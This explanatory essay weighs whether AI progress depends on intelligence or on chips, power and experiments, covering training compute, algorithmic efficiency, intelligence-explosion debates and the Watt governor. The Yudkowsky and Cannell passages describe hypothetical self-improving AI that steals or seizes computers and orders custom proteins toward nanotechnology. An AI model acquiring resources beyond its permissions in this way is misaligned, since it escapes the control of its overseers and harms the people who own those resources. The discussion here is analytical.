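# Intelligence or physical constraints: what drives AI progress

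## What the two views claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly over the past decade, and researchers disagree about what sets the pace. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks a system can finish on its own, counted in the time they would take a person. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how far AI now contributes to its own development, reports that in March 2024 the company's language model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later a newer Claude model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that another could complete twelve-hour tasks. Over those two years, researchers found better ways to build such models, and their employers bought many more chips and the electricity to run them.

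One view holds that AI progress comes from intelligence, until now mostly human and from now on increasingly artificial, and that chips and energy are details a good enough thinker can work around. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the boldest version of this view in 1965, when he described machines that design still better machines. The opposing view holds that AI progress is a physical process whose speed depends on chips, power, experiments and the time each step takes. If the first view is right, a laboratory that automates its own research could progress quickly on the chips it already owns, whereas under the second it would have to wait for factories and power lines.

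### How laboratories train a language model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads trillions of words of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After each prediction, training adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The error that remains is the pretraining loss, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in science or programming, a checker scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The text and the problems are the training data. Every adjustment to the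 weights also takes compute, meaning calculation, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Multiplying two numbers is one FLOP. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

No theory predicts exactly which design or mixture of text will work best, so laboratories first train many smaller models, compare them, and use the best designs and mixtures in the final run. The computation used in these trials is a laboratory's research compute, and it draws on the same chips that do the final training and serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track three things, including how laboratories divide their chips among these uses.

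Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows with invented numbers how a company might measure it. The company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are a little over three times as efficient. Together, the extra compute and better methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. For real models, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

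The two factors are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. In 2017 and 2018 developers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts this among the big improvements in method, but also reports that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens as compute grows. Someone had to invent the Transformer, but much of its value appeared only when others bought the chips to use it at scale. A method whose advantage grows with compute is called a scale-dependent algorithm.

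### Three meanings of "incidental"

People who call hardware incidental to AI progress can mean quite different things, and readers easily confuse an argument for one claim with an argument for another.

- *Portability*: the same program could run on different hardware. The usual word for the physical stuff that a mind or program runs on is its substrate, whether that is neurons or chips and the power that feeds them.
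- *History*: growth in hardware explains little of the progress that AI has made so far.
- *Workaround*: a better thinker could get round a shortage of hardware.

A program can be able to run on any hardware even when progress depends on adding more hardware. Consider a bakery where the recipe stands for the program, the ovens for the hardware and loaves per day for progress. The recipe works in any oven, gas or electric. The owner raised output tenfold by buying nine more ovens, all ten now run full day and night, and the bread can't bake any faster. The added ovens account for the growth, and no cleverness can increase the output of the ten.

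Suppose a baker has one old brick oven, and the sourdough fails in any other. Over ten years, the baker triples the oven's output by stacking the loaves more tightly and wasting less heat. None of the growth comes from hardware, so the history claim is true here. But the recipe still works only in that oven, which is now full, so these methods can't raise output any further.

Only the workaround claim holds for a village bakery that also depends on brick ovens and grew by building more of them. When a wall collapses, the bakery loses half its ovens. The baker, who never needed to find a workaround before, works out a shorter bake and a night shift, and sells as many loaves as ever.

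AI has its own versions of these cases. A trained model is a file of weights, and engineers can run it on chips from different makers and get practically the same answers. But one cannot infer from this portability how many chips the model took to train or how many its successor will take. It is more tempting to infer the workaround claim from the history claim. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which is the history claim, or close to it. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because laboratories relied partly on compute to develop their better methods. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's article in the Chinese technology press, the compute goes into experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data,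 which is training material that other models generate. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, similarly credits algorithmic progress with perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress and lists compute for experiments among the inputs to algorithmic progress.

One can also hold the workaround claim without the history claim. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that once AI does the research itself, improvement in algorithms might accelerate "without needing more hardware". This forecast is about a new situation, so it could come true even if chips had driven most of the progress until then.

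### The physical view

The version of the physical view worth debating grants that intelligence matters. It holds that ability, chips, power, data and experiments all affect one another as they change, and that the slowest steps determine how fast AI progresses. A cruder version holds that extra intelligence adds very little because the world is slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismisses that version as implausible in an essay on what powerful AI could achieve.

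If the drivers of AI progress change together, they form a dynamical system, which is a set of quantities that change over time according to rules linking them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses an animal population as a simple example. If the number of rabbits grows by a tenth each year, 100 rabbits become 110, then 121, and the yearly increase keeps growing. If the model also includes overcrowding, the effect is too weak to notice at first, but the curve eventually flattens. A model of AI progress in this style has several such quantities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents one in which investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, so a laboratory that slows its buying of chips also slows its discovery of methods. The model's assumptions rule out a runaway driven by software alone, so it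 can be used to work out what the physical view implies, but not as evidence for that view.

The rabbits are also an example of a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. In AI, a model helps to write and test the code that trains its successor, and the successor helps more. If this loop makes ability grow at a rapidly accelerating rate, the result is an intelligence explosion. That depends partly on how much each round yields. Davidson measures this with a returns ratio *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs grow by 10 percent and efficiency by 20 percent, *r* is 2. In the models Davidson discusses, with hardware fixed, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

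The length of each round, the loop's generation time, also matters. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops, which run through software, better chip designs and building more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Fitting a new chip technology into existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months. A new factory takes years to build, and even a brilliant idea for one has no effect until it is built.

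The binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei) gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. Planes and pilots are complements, because each is of little use without the other. Inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of another, as when a bakery replaces a broken gas oven with an electric one. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes researchers and chips as complements in AI research, because a researcher without chips cannot test an idea, and chips sit idle or do pointless work if nobody supplies ideas to test.

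Labour and compute can be complements to different degrees, though, and the degree matters. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour (human or artificial) to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress about 46 percent faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A laboratory that loses half its research compute can offset the loss with about 76 percent more labour, so anyone who adopts the formula already accepts much of the workaround claim. If labour and compute were strict complements, as with the planes, no number of extra researchers could offset the loss.

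Even where AI speeds up most of the work, the rest limits the overall gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for writing code and one for a training run that can't be sped up. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster cuts the nine months to about three days, but the project still takes more than a month. The project finishes about nine times faster, and even instant coding would make it only ten times faster. Anthropic reports that as Claude produced more code, review by human engineers became a new bottleneck. The scarce input in that case was people's attention, so the binding constraint isn't necessarily computing hardware.

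Few authors fully hold either view. Anthropic accepts that chip fabrication, the electricity grid or the bandwidth between chips may be the constraint "rather than intelligence itself", but considers a stall of that kind unlikely. It also expects that if AI systems build their own successors, the pace will depend on the availability of compute or how quickly the systems find efficiencies. Amodei argues that other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but that over time it gets around more of them, though never around physical laws. Someone who accepts this can believe that intelligence will get around such constraints by 2040 but not by next year.

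Not every sceptic of an intelligence explosion holds the physical view. The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Part of his argument is that ideas get harder to find, which would slow even a laboratory with plenty of chips.

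### What kind of evidence bears on each claim

Claims about portability have to be tested by demonstration and conceptual argument. Engineers routinely demonstrate that ordinary software is portable, but philosophers still dispute whether minds are. Data on chip purchases or test scores won't help them settle it.

Evaluating the claim about history requires estimating how much compute and better methods each contributed to past gains. Epoch AI does this by combining data on the capabilities of successive models with data on their training compute. An accurate estimate of the past can still mislead about a future in which compute stops growing, as Davidson shows with the same invented company. To learn how much its 2026 methods would have helped without new chips, the company should try them at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. The older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting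 model. The gain from methods alone falls from a little over 3 times to 2.5 times, because some of it depended on the larger run.

The most informative cases for the workaround claim are those in which research effort grew and hardware did not, such as a laboratory cut off from new chips or a team that keeps improving its methods on a fixed amount of compute. Such cases are hard to find because talent, spending and chips have risen together through most of AI's recent history, and there is no way to tell from that record what would have happened if one of them had stopped. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate what would follow if research effort could substitute for hardware to a given degree, but they have to supply the degree themselves. Older episodes of rapid growth, especially the Industrial Revolution, include cases in which ideas and energy did not always grow together,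 but applying them to AI relies on an analogy between steam engines and language models.

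## Arguments that intelligence is the driver

### Good's argument

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

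Good's intelligence explosion follows only if each machine improves enough on its designer. If a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, and every successor does the same, ability grows without limit. If each improvement is only half the size of the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), ability levels off about 21 percent above where it started, even though every machine designed a better one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treats the size of these improvements as the central question. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's argument depends on something like this premise, which he did not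 defend.

Good's conclusion also depends on design being the slow part of making better machines. If building and testing each one takes scarce chips or several years, even a brilliant designer has to wait. Good did consider hardware. In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he guessed that computers would send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain but would still need to be "ultraparallel", with many parts working at once. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

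### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI spends effort on better algorithms or on faster and larger hardware, and the improved AI has more effort to spend. To show how much depends on the return, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built in Chicago in 1942. The key number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In Chicago *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

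It grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same multiplication per round can therefore run about a thousand times faster or slower, depending on the delay between rounds. Yudkowsky uses the pile to distinguish three positions on AI, not to claim that minds behave like uranium.

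In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if ability grows with the logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of ability. Reinvesting those 3 gives 1,003 units of work, which yield 3.001 units of ability. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually. In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short.

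Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, and his argument depends on short delays as much as on high returns. An investment that returns a hundredfold after a year is far worse than one that returns 0.1 percent every hour, since the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year. He therefore expects an AI to improve its own code first, then rent or steal existing computers, and build new chip factories last. The hourly gains continue only while the AI keeps finding further improvements of 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky accepts that improvements to the code will eventually reach a ceiling, but expects the AI to be clever enough by then to invent a faster way of making hardware. This is a very strong version of the claim that intelligence can work around physical constraints.

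### Human evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the returns are high. Over roughly five million years, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and ability grew enormously. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each further improvement, or a hundredfold increase in brain tissue. He takes this as evidence against the fizzle, at least the version in which every gain in ability requires exponentially more hardware.

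Natural selection works by random mutation without foresight, and its methods stayed much the same throughout the period. If this process produced steady gains, a designer that becomes more capable with each gain should produce accelerating ones. Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI will either get stuck early or take off, with only a narrow range in between.

Part of this evidence suggests that hardware matters. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, evolution could have shrunk the brain and used the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky argues from this that the returns on thinking were not falling sharply. It also shows that algorithms and hardware were complements in our ancestors.

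The fossils also don't fully support the conclusion, because evolution tested each change on living animals, one generation after another. They show that trial and error can improve minds at a steady pace, but not how far a designer could get by thinking, with few trials.

### Hanson's reply: many small contributions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated these ideas with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools, keeps them secret and plans to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to improve the work of improving computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext.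 But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argues that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly and directly a project's output becomes its next input. Engelbart's mouse helped engineers work, but it did not give them better brains. He later made the same point about all of human history. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they could never enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent.

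Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what separated humans from chimpanzees. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias about their live debate in 2011, Hanson credits culture. He argues that once language let people share insights well enough, knowledge accumulated without any great improvement in the design of the brain. If that is right, humanity's lead over chimpanzees is mostly a one-time gain from learning to share knowledge, and we should not expect an AI with a better mind to repeat it. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such a threshold but doubts that they are far past it, since people still cannot copy a skill from one head to another.

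Yudkowsky argues that more people can't always substitute for better thinking, and gives a 1999 chess game as an example. Garry Kasparov took four months to beat a team of more than fifty thousand people, who voted on their moves with help from young chess stars. But Kasparov was reading the team's online discussion during the game, which Yudkowsky concedes substantially weakens the example.

In 2008, Hanson suggested that the world economy might come to double every week to month. He argues only against a "local" explosion, in which one small team's AI overtakes everyone else, as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares expecting a local explosion to hearing in the year 1000 that industry will involve iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith who forges an industry single-handed and waves it about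 in the town square. Intelligence could still drive progress if it were spread across thousands of teams that each contributed a little.

In the same post, Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years, also writes that advances in hardware drive most software innovation, because good ideas are available but have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them. Yudkowsky holds the opposite, that most of the story of AI has been about software. According to AI Impacts, Hanson would reconsider if someone pointed to single, large innovations that greatly improved a system. The Transformer is an obvious candidate, but its advantage grows with compute, so Hanson could also count it as an idea whose value depended on cheap hardware.

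### The brain as proof of possibility

The human brain is a general intelligence that runs on about 20 watts, and the whole body uses about 100. In *But won’t we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this as proof that no fundamental obstacle prevents a general intelligence from running on the power of a large light bulb. People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 365 million, whereas language models are trained on trillions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if laboratories run short of data, progress will slow only until someone invents a method that needs less.

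Comparing how many words people and language models learn from makes the brain look slightly more efficient than it is, because people also learn from sight and touch, and evolution supplied much of the brain's structure in advance. Still, the comparison shows that a mind need not read trillions of words. It is unclear how long researchers will take to find a method that needs far less text, or whether that method will suit the chips they have.

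Physics limits how much calculation 20 watts can power. When a computer erases a bit, for instance by setting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, it destroys information, and the laws of thermodynamics require it to give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

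Yudkowsky compares this figure with a rough estimate of brain activity. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each activates perhaps once a second. The energy used per activation would therefore be enough for about 70 million erasures at the limit. If an ideal machine ran the same process a million times faster on the same 20 watts, it would still have enough energy for about 70 erasures per activation. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky asks whether researchers at that speed would still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips, as human engineers did.

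### Cannell's case that the brain is already efficient

The engineer Jacob Cannell accepts the Landauer limit but disputes what Yudkowsky infers from it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that a design can be far from an ultimate physical limit and still be efficient, just as a car can be a good vehicle even though it travels far below the speed of light. He places the brain at or near the Pareto frontier. A design is on this frontier when any improvement in one respect makes it worse in another, as when a larger wing gives more lift but also more drag. Gietelink Oldenziel calls Cannell's claim about the brain radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

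Cannell assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. A millionfold gain in energy efficiency would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, enough to erase about 35 bits at the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Yudkowsky's figures allow about 70, so the two nearly agree on the physics. They disagree about whether a few dozen erasures at that limit could perform one synaptic operation. Cannell thinks not, because a reliable operation takes more energy than the minimum. A synapse also adjusts the strength of a signal, which is roughly a multiplication, and a digital circuit takes hundreds of elementary steps to multiply two eight-bit numbers. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle escape the limit, but Cannell expects them to be slower, larger and more prone to error.

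If hardware cannot quickly become far more efficient, an AI would need more of it to improve quickly. When GPT-4 was the largest model, Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million top-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Training a model to human level might take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and each level beyond that perhaps ten times more. At the high end, an AI that seized every chip would need about ten days to gain one further level. Cannell grants that at the low end it might gain three levels in a week. Chipmakers have since multiplied the supply, so these durations are out of date, but the calculation can be repeated with current figures.

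Cannell also doubts that software will supply the missing factor. Programmers learned to use each new games console fully within a few years, and even a clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced similar circuits for intelligence in several separate lineages, and AI researchers have since rediscovered many of them. Cannell infers that a design thousands of times better, if it exists, must be very hard to find.

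One reply is that a limit on efficiency per watt doesn't limit total computation. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains, so even hardware no more efficient than the brain would allow a vast amount of thinking. This rebuts the claim that machines can't greatly exceed human ability, though Cannell doesn't make that claim. But the reply depends on adding chips and power stations, so anyone who makes it can't also hold that hardware is incidental.

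A better reply is that heat limits don't determine how good algorithms can be. An AI can rewrite its code to make better use of each operation without changing its chips. Cannell's argument about software is much weaker than the one about hardware, because the repeated discovery of similar circuits doesn't show how much better a different circuit could be. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, which suggests that recent software was well short of the best possible. This rate of improvement is still much slower than the jump within days or weeks that Cannell set out to refute.

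### "Thinkism"

Fast, abundant thinking would not be enough if progress is held up by a lack of knowledge about the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it does not contain the necessary data. Someone has to run the experiments, which can go no faster than the cells' metabolism allows. In Kelly's view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

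Kelly's essay accepts that people can probably build machines as smart as themselves, perhaps smarter, and that such machines would speed up science, but it rejects the idea that results would be instant. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later restatement in The Technium, adds that persistence and imagination often matter more in science than IQ. Kelly (2017) also argues that cost will constrain attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the brain as proof.

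Protein folding has since provided a partial test of Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, in which an AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom ones from a laboratory by email and soon has molecular machines that build faster computers. Yudkowsky wrote that if prediction turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow "very soon thereafter". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict most protein structures well, but no such nanotechnology has followed. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that could not have carried out the rest of the plan. But AlphaFold also relied on physical experiments, since it learned from structures that researchers had spent decades determining in the laboratory.

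Amodei turns Kelly's objection into a list of factors that limit the returns to intelligence. Experiments on cells, animals and hardware run at a fixed speed, and many must be done one after another. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow clinical trials. Physical law sets absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

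Amodei nevertheless expects a great deal from intelligence. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that better thinkers could have seen this sooner, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries might come at ten times the rate or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Amodei is more restrained than Good about AI that improves AI. Amodei thinks it will probably happen but will affect the rest of science less than one might imagine, because the other factors will become the limits.

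### Fewer and better experiments

A sufficiently intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 components is faulty, and a week-long test can show whether any chosen group contains it. Testing the components one at a time could take 1,023 weeks, nearly twenty years. Testing half of them, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on, takes ten weeks. It is faster still to number the components in binary, with ten digits each, and run ten tests at once, one for each digit position, on all the components that have a 1 in that position. Each result gives one digit of the faulty component's number, so the tests identify it in one week.

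So planning alone can cut twenty years to a week. It can't cut the time further, because each test lasts a week. Picking one component out of 1,024 takes at least ten yes-or-no answers, so finishing in a week requires enough equipment to run ten tests at once. With only one test rig, even a brilliant experimenter needs ten weeks.

Fields differ in how much room they have for such savings. Yudkowsky points out that theoretical mathematics advances about as fast as people can think, while faster-thinking astronomers would mostly become more frustrated about telescope time. As a rough test, he suggests that a laboratory that closes overnight so its researchers can sleep must be limited mainly by their thinking, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their instruments' time. AI laboratories run their chips through the night, so by this test their research is closer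 to astronomy than to mathematics. Better thinking can still help them, just as a good astronomer learns more from the same night at the telescope.

Yudkowsky accepts that slow instruments could hold back a fast-thinking AI, just as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago pile. He replies that such an AI would work on building faster instruments, and that the delay might look short from outside. Kelly would answer that building and testing those instruments also takes calendar time. Neither measures how long it would take. For AI research, that depends on how much a laboratory can learn from each unit of research compute.

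### Which meaning of "incidental" each argument supports

The brain proves that living tissue can run a general intelligence on 20 watts. This comes closest to supporting the claim that intelligence is portable, but it covers only one substrate. The claim that chips could run the same intelligence also requires the premise that the pattern of a brain's calculation is what matters. Good assumed this premise, and Kelly and Cannell largely accept it.

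Hominid brains grew only fourfold, so better algorithms probably account for most of the gain in ability. This supports a version of the claim that better software drove past progress, though for hominids and not for AI. For AI, Yudkowsky's view that software produced most of the progress contradicts Hanson's view that software improved as hardware got cheaper, and the disagreement can be settled only by measurement. Hanson's view that progress comes from many small contributions is compatible with either answer.

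Good's argument, Yudkowsky's account of reinvestment and the case for better experiments all support the workaround claim. They make it plausible that a better thinker gets more out of the same chips, perhaps much more. They don't establish that the gains would continue for long on a fixed stock of chips, as an intelligence explosion without new hardware would require. Cannell and Kelly deny that intelligence could get round the physical limits within days or weeks, and the evidence so far favours them. Amodei's view that intelligence gets round more of these limits over the years is compatible with theirs.

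## Arguments that a mind depends on its physical system and its timing

Good assumed that a machine could think if it carried out the same pattern of calculation as a brain. This assumption rests on functionalism, a philosophical theory that defines each mental state by its place in a pattern of causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that leads to distress and attempts to escape. This definition doesn't mention neurons. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very different from ours. Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if systems made of different materials can have it.

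Many cognitive scientists went further and thought the pattern was a computation. In 1976 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that intelligence comes from manipulating symbols according to rules. Such a computation has a fixed order of steps but no fixed speed. A child who adds 47 and 38 in a minute and an accountant who does it in a second may go through the same steps.

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, rejected this picture. His dynamical hypothesis, which he set out in 1995 and restated in 1998, holds that people and animals think by means of quantities that change continuously and influence one another. On this view, the time a mental process takes is part of what the process is. Van Gelder's best-known example was a device that controls the speed of a steam engine.

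### The Watt governor

A steam engine in a factory has to turn the machinery at a steady speed, even though the load changes whenever someone starts or stops a machine. In the late eighteenth century James Watt solved this with a device that millers already used in windmills. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which gears connect to a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When a new machine adds to the load, the flywheel and spindle slow and the balls drop. As they drop, a linkage opens the steam valve, so the engine speeds up again. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and the linkage partly closes the valve.

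Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard equation for the arms:

ψ″ = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) ψ′

Here ψ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, ψ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and ψ″ is how fast ψ′ is changing. The flywheel turns at ω radians per second and the spindle at *n*ω, where *n* is the gear ratio. The first term on the right is the outward swing that the rotation causes, which grows with the square of the speed. The second is the pull of gravity, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *l* is the length of an arm. The third is friction, which opposes the arms' movement and depends on a friction constant *b* and the mass *m* of a ball.

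A second equation describes the engine:

Iω′ = k cos ψ − G

*I* is the flywheel's moment of inertia, or its resistance to changes in speed, and *G* is the torque, or turning force, that the load exerts against it. The engine's torque is *k* when the arms hang straight down and the valve is fully open. As the arms rise, cos ψ shrinks, and so does the engine's torque. The equation for the arms includes the engine's speed, and the equation for the engine includes the arms' angle, so one has to solve the two together.

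When nothing is changing, the equations reduce to cos ψ = G/k and (nω)² = g/(l cos ψ). If the arms are 30 centimetres long and the load is half of *k*, the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns about 77 times a minute. If the load then rises by 10 percent, the arms drop to about 57 degrees and the spindle slows by less than 5 percent, to about 74 turns a minute. If the valve did not move, the engine in this model would slow until it stopped.

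These figures give the speed at which the engine can settle, but it may never do so. The arms can rise too far and close the valve too much, which slows the engine so much that the arms then drop too low, with each swing bigger than the last. The standard mathematical test for stability, applied to the two equations, shows that the engine settles only if b/m is greater than 2G/(Iω). This means that m/b, the time friction alone would take to cut the arms' movement to about a third, has to be less than half of Iω/G, the time the load would take to stop the flywheel with no steam. If the load would stop the flywheel in ten seconds, friction has to cut the arms' movement to about a third in under five. If friction takes longer than that, the governor makes the engine less steady, even if it has the right parts.

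### A governor that calculates

Van Gelder compared Watt's device with an imaginary governor that works like a computer program. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* sets out the steps this governor would follow. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they match, it measures the speed again. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Wheeler's *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (1993) draws on an early draft of van Gelder's argument and lists the parts such a governor would need, including a speedometer, a pressure gauge, devices for the calculations and an executive to keep the steps in order.

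Both governors could keep an engine steady, but Watt's has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting. At each moment the speed of the engine determines how the arms will move, while the position of the arms, through the valve, determines how the speed will change. Wheeler calls this relationship dynamical coupling.

The list of steps for the calculating governor would be the same whether each step took a microsecond or a tenth of a second. An engineer has to make sure the whole cycle finishes before the engine's speed drifts too far, but that requirement comes from the engine and isn't part of the program. The equations for Watt's governor, however, describe rates of change, so they can't be stated without time.

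Van Gelder claims that human thought is more like Watt's governor, and in 1998 he supported this with studies of people. In one, the psychologist Scott Kelso and coworkers studied how people wag their index fingers. At low speeds, people can move the fingers either in step or in alternation. As they speed up, alternation becomes unstable, and the fingers fall into step. A single equation describes this: φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ, where φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in the cycle and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. (This *b* is unrelated to friction.) Alternation (φ = 180°) is stable only while b/a is above one quarter. A list of steps without durations couldn't explain the switch, because only the speed changed.

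### Whether the arms represent the speed

Van Gelder also argued that Watt's governor doesn't represent anything. He opposed the computational theory that thinking is the manipulation of representations, which are internal states that stand for things. If a device could do a demanding job without representations, perhaps a mind could too.

Bechtel replies that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the engine. In his account, one thing represents another if some process uses it as a stand-in. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that could. Van Gelder objected that the angle doesn't track the speed properly, since the arms lag whenever the speed changes. Bechtel answers that a representation can be wrong. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation detector's alarms stand for radiation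 even though every alarm so far has been false.

Van Gelder's main objection was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, which is a subtler relationship than one representing the other. Bechtel sees no conflict between the two relationships. He may be right, because a car's speedometer represents the speed even though the driver uses the reading to change the speed.

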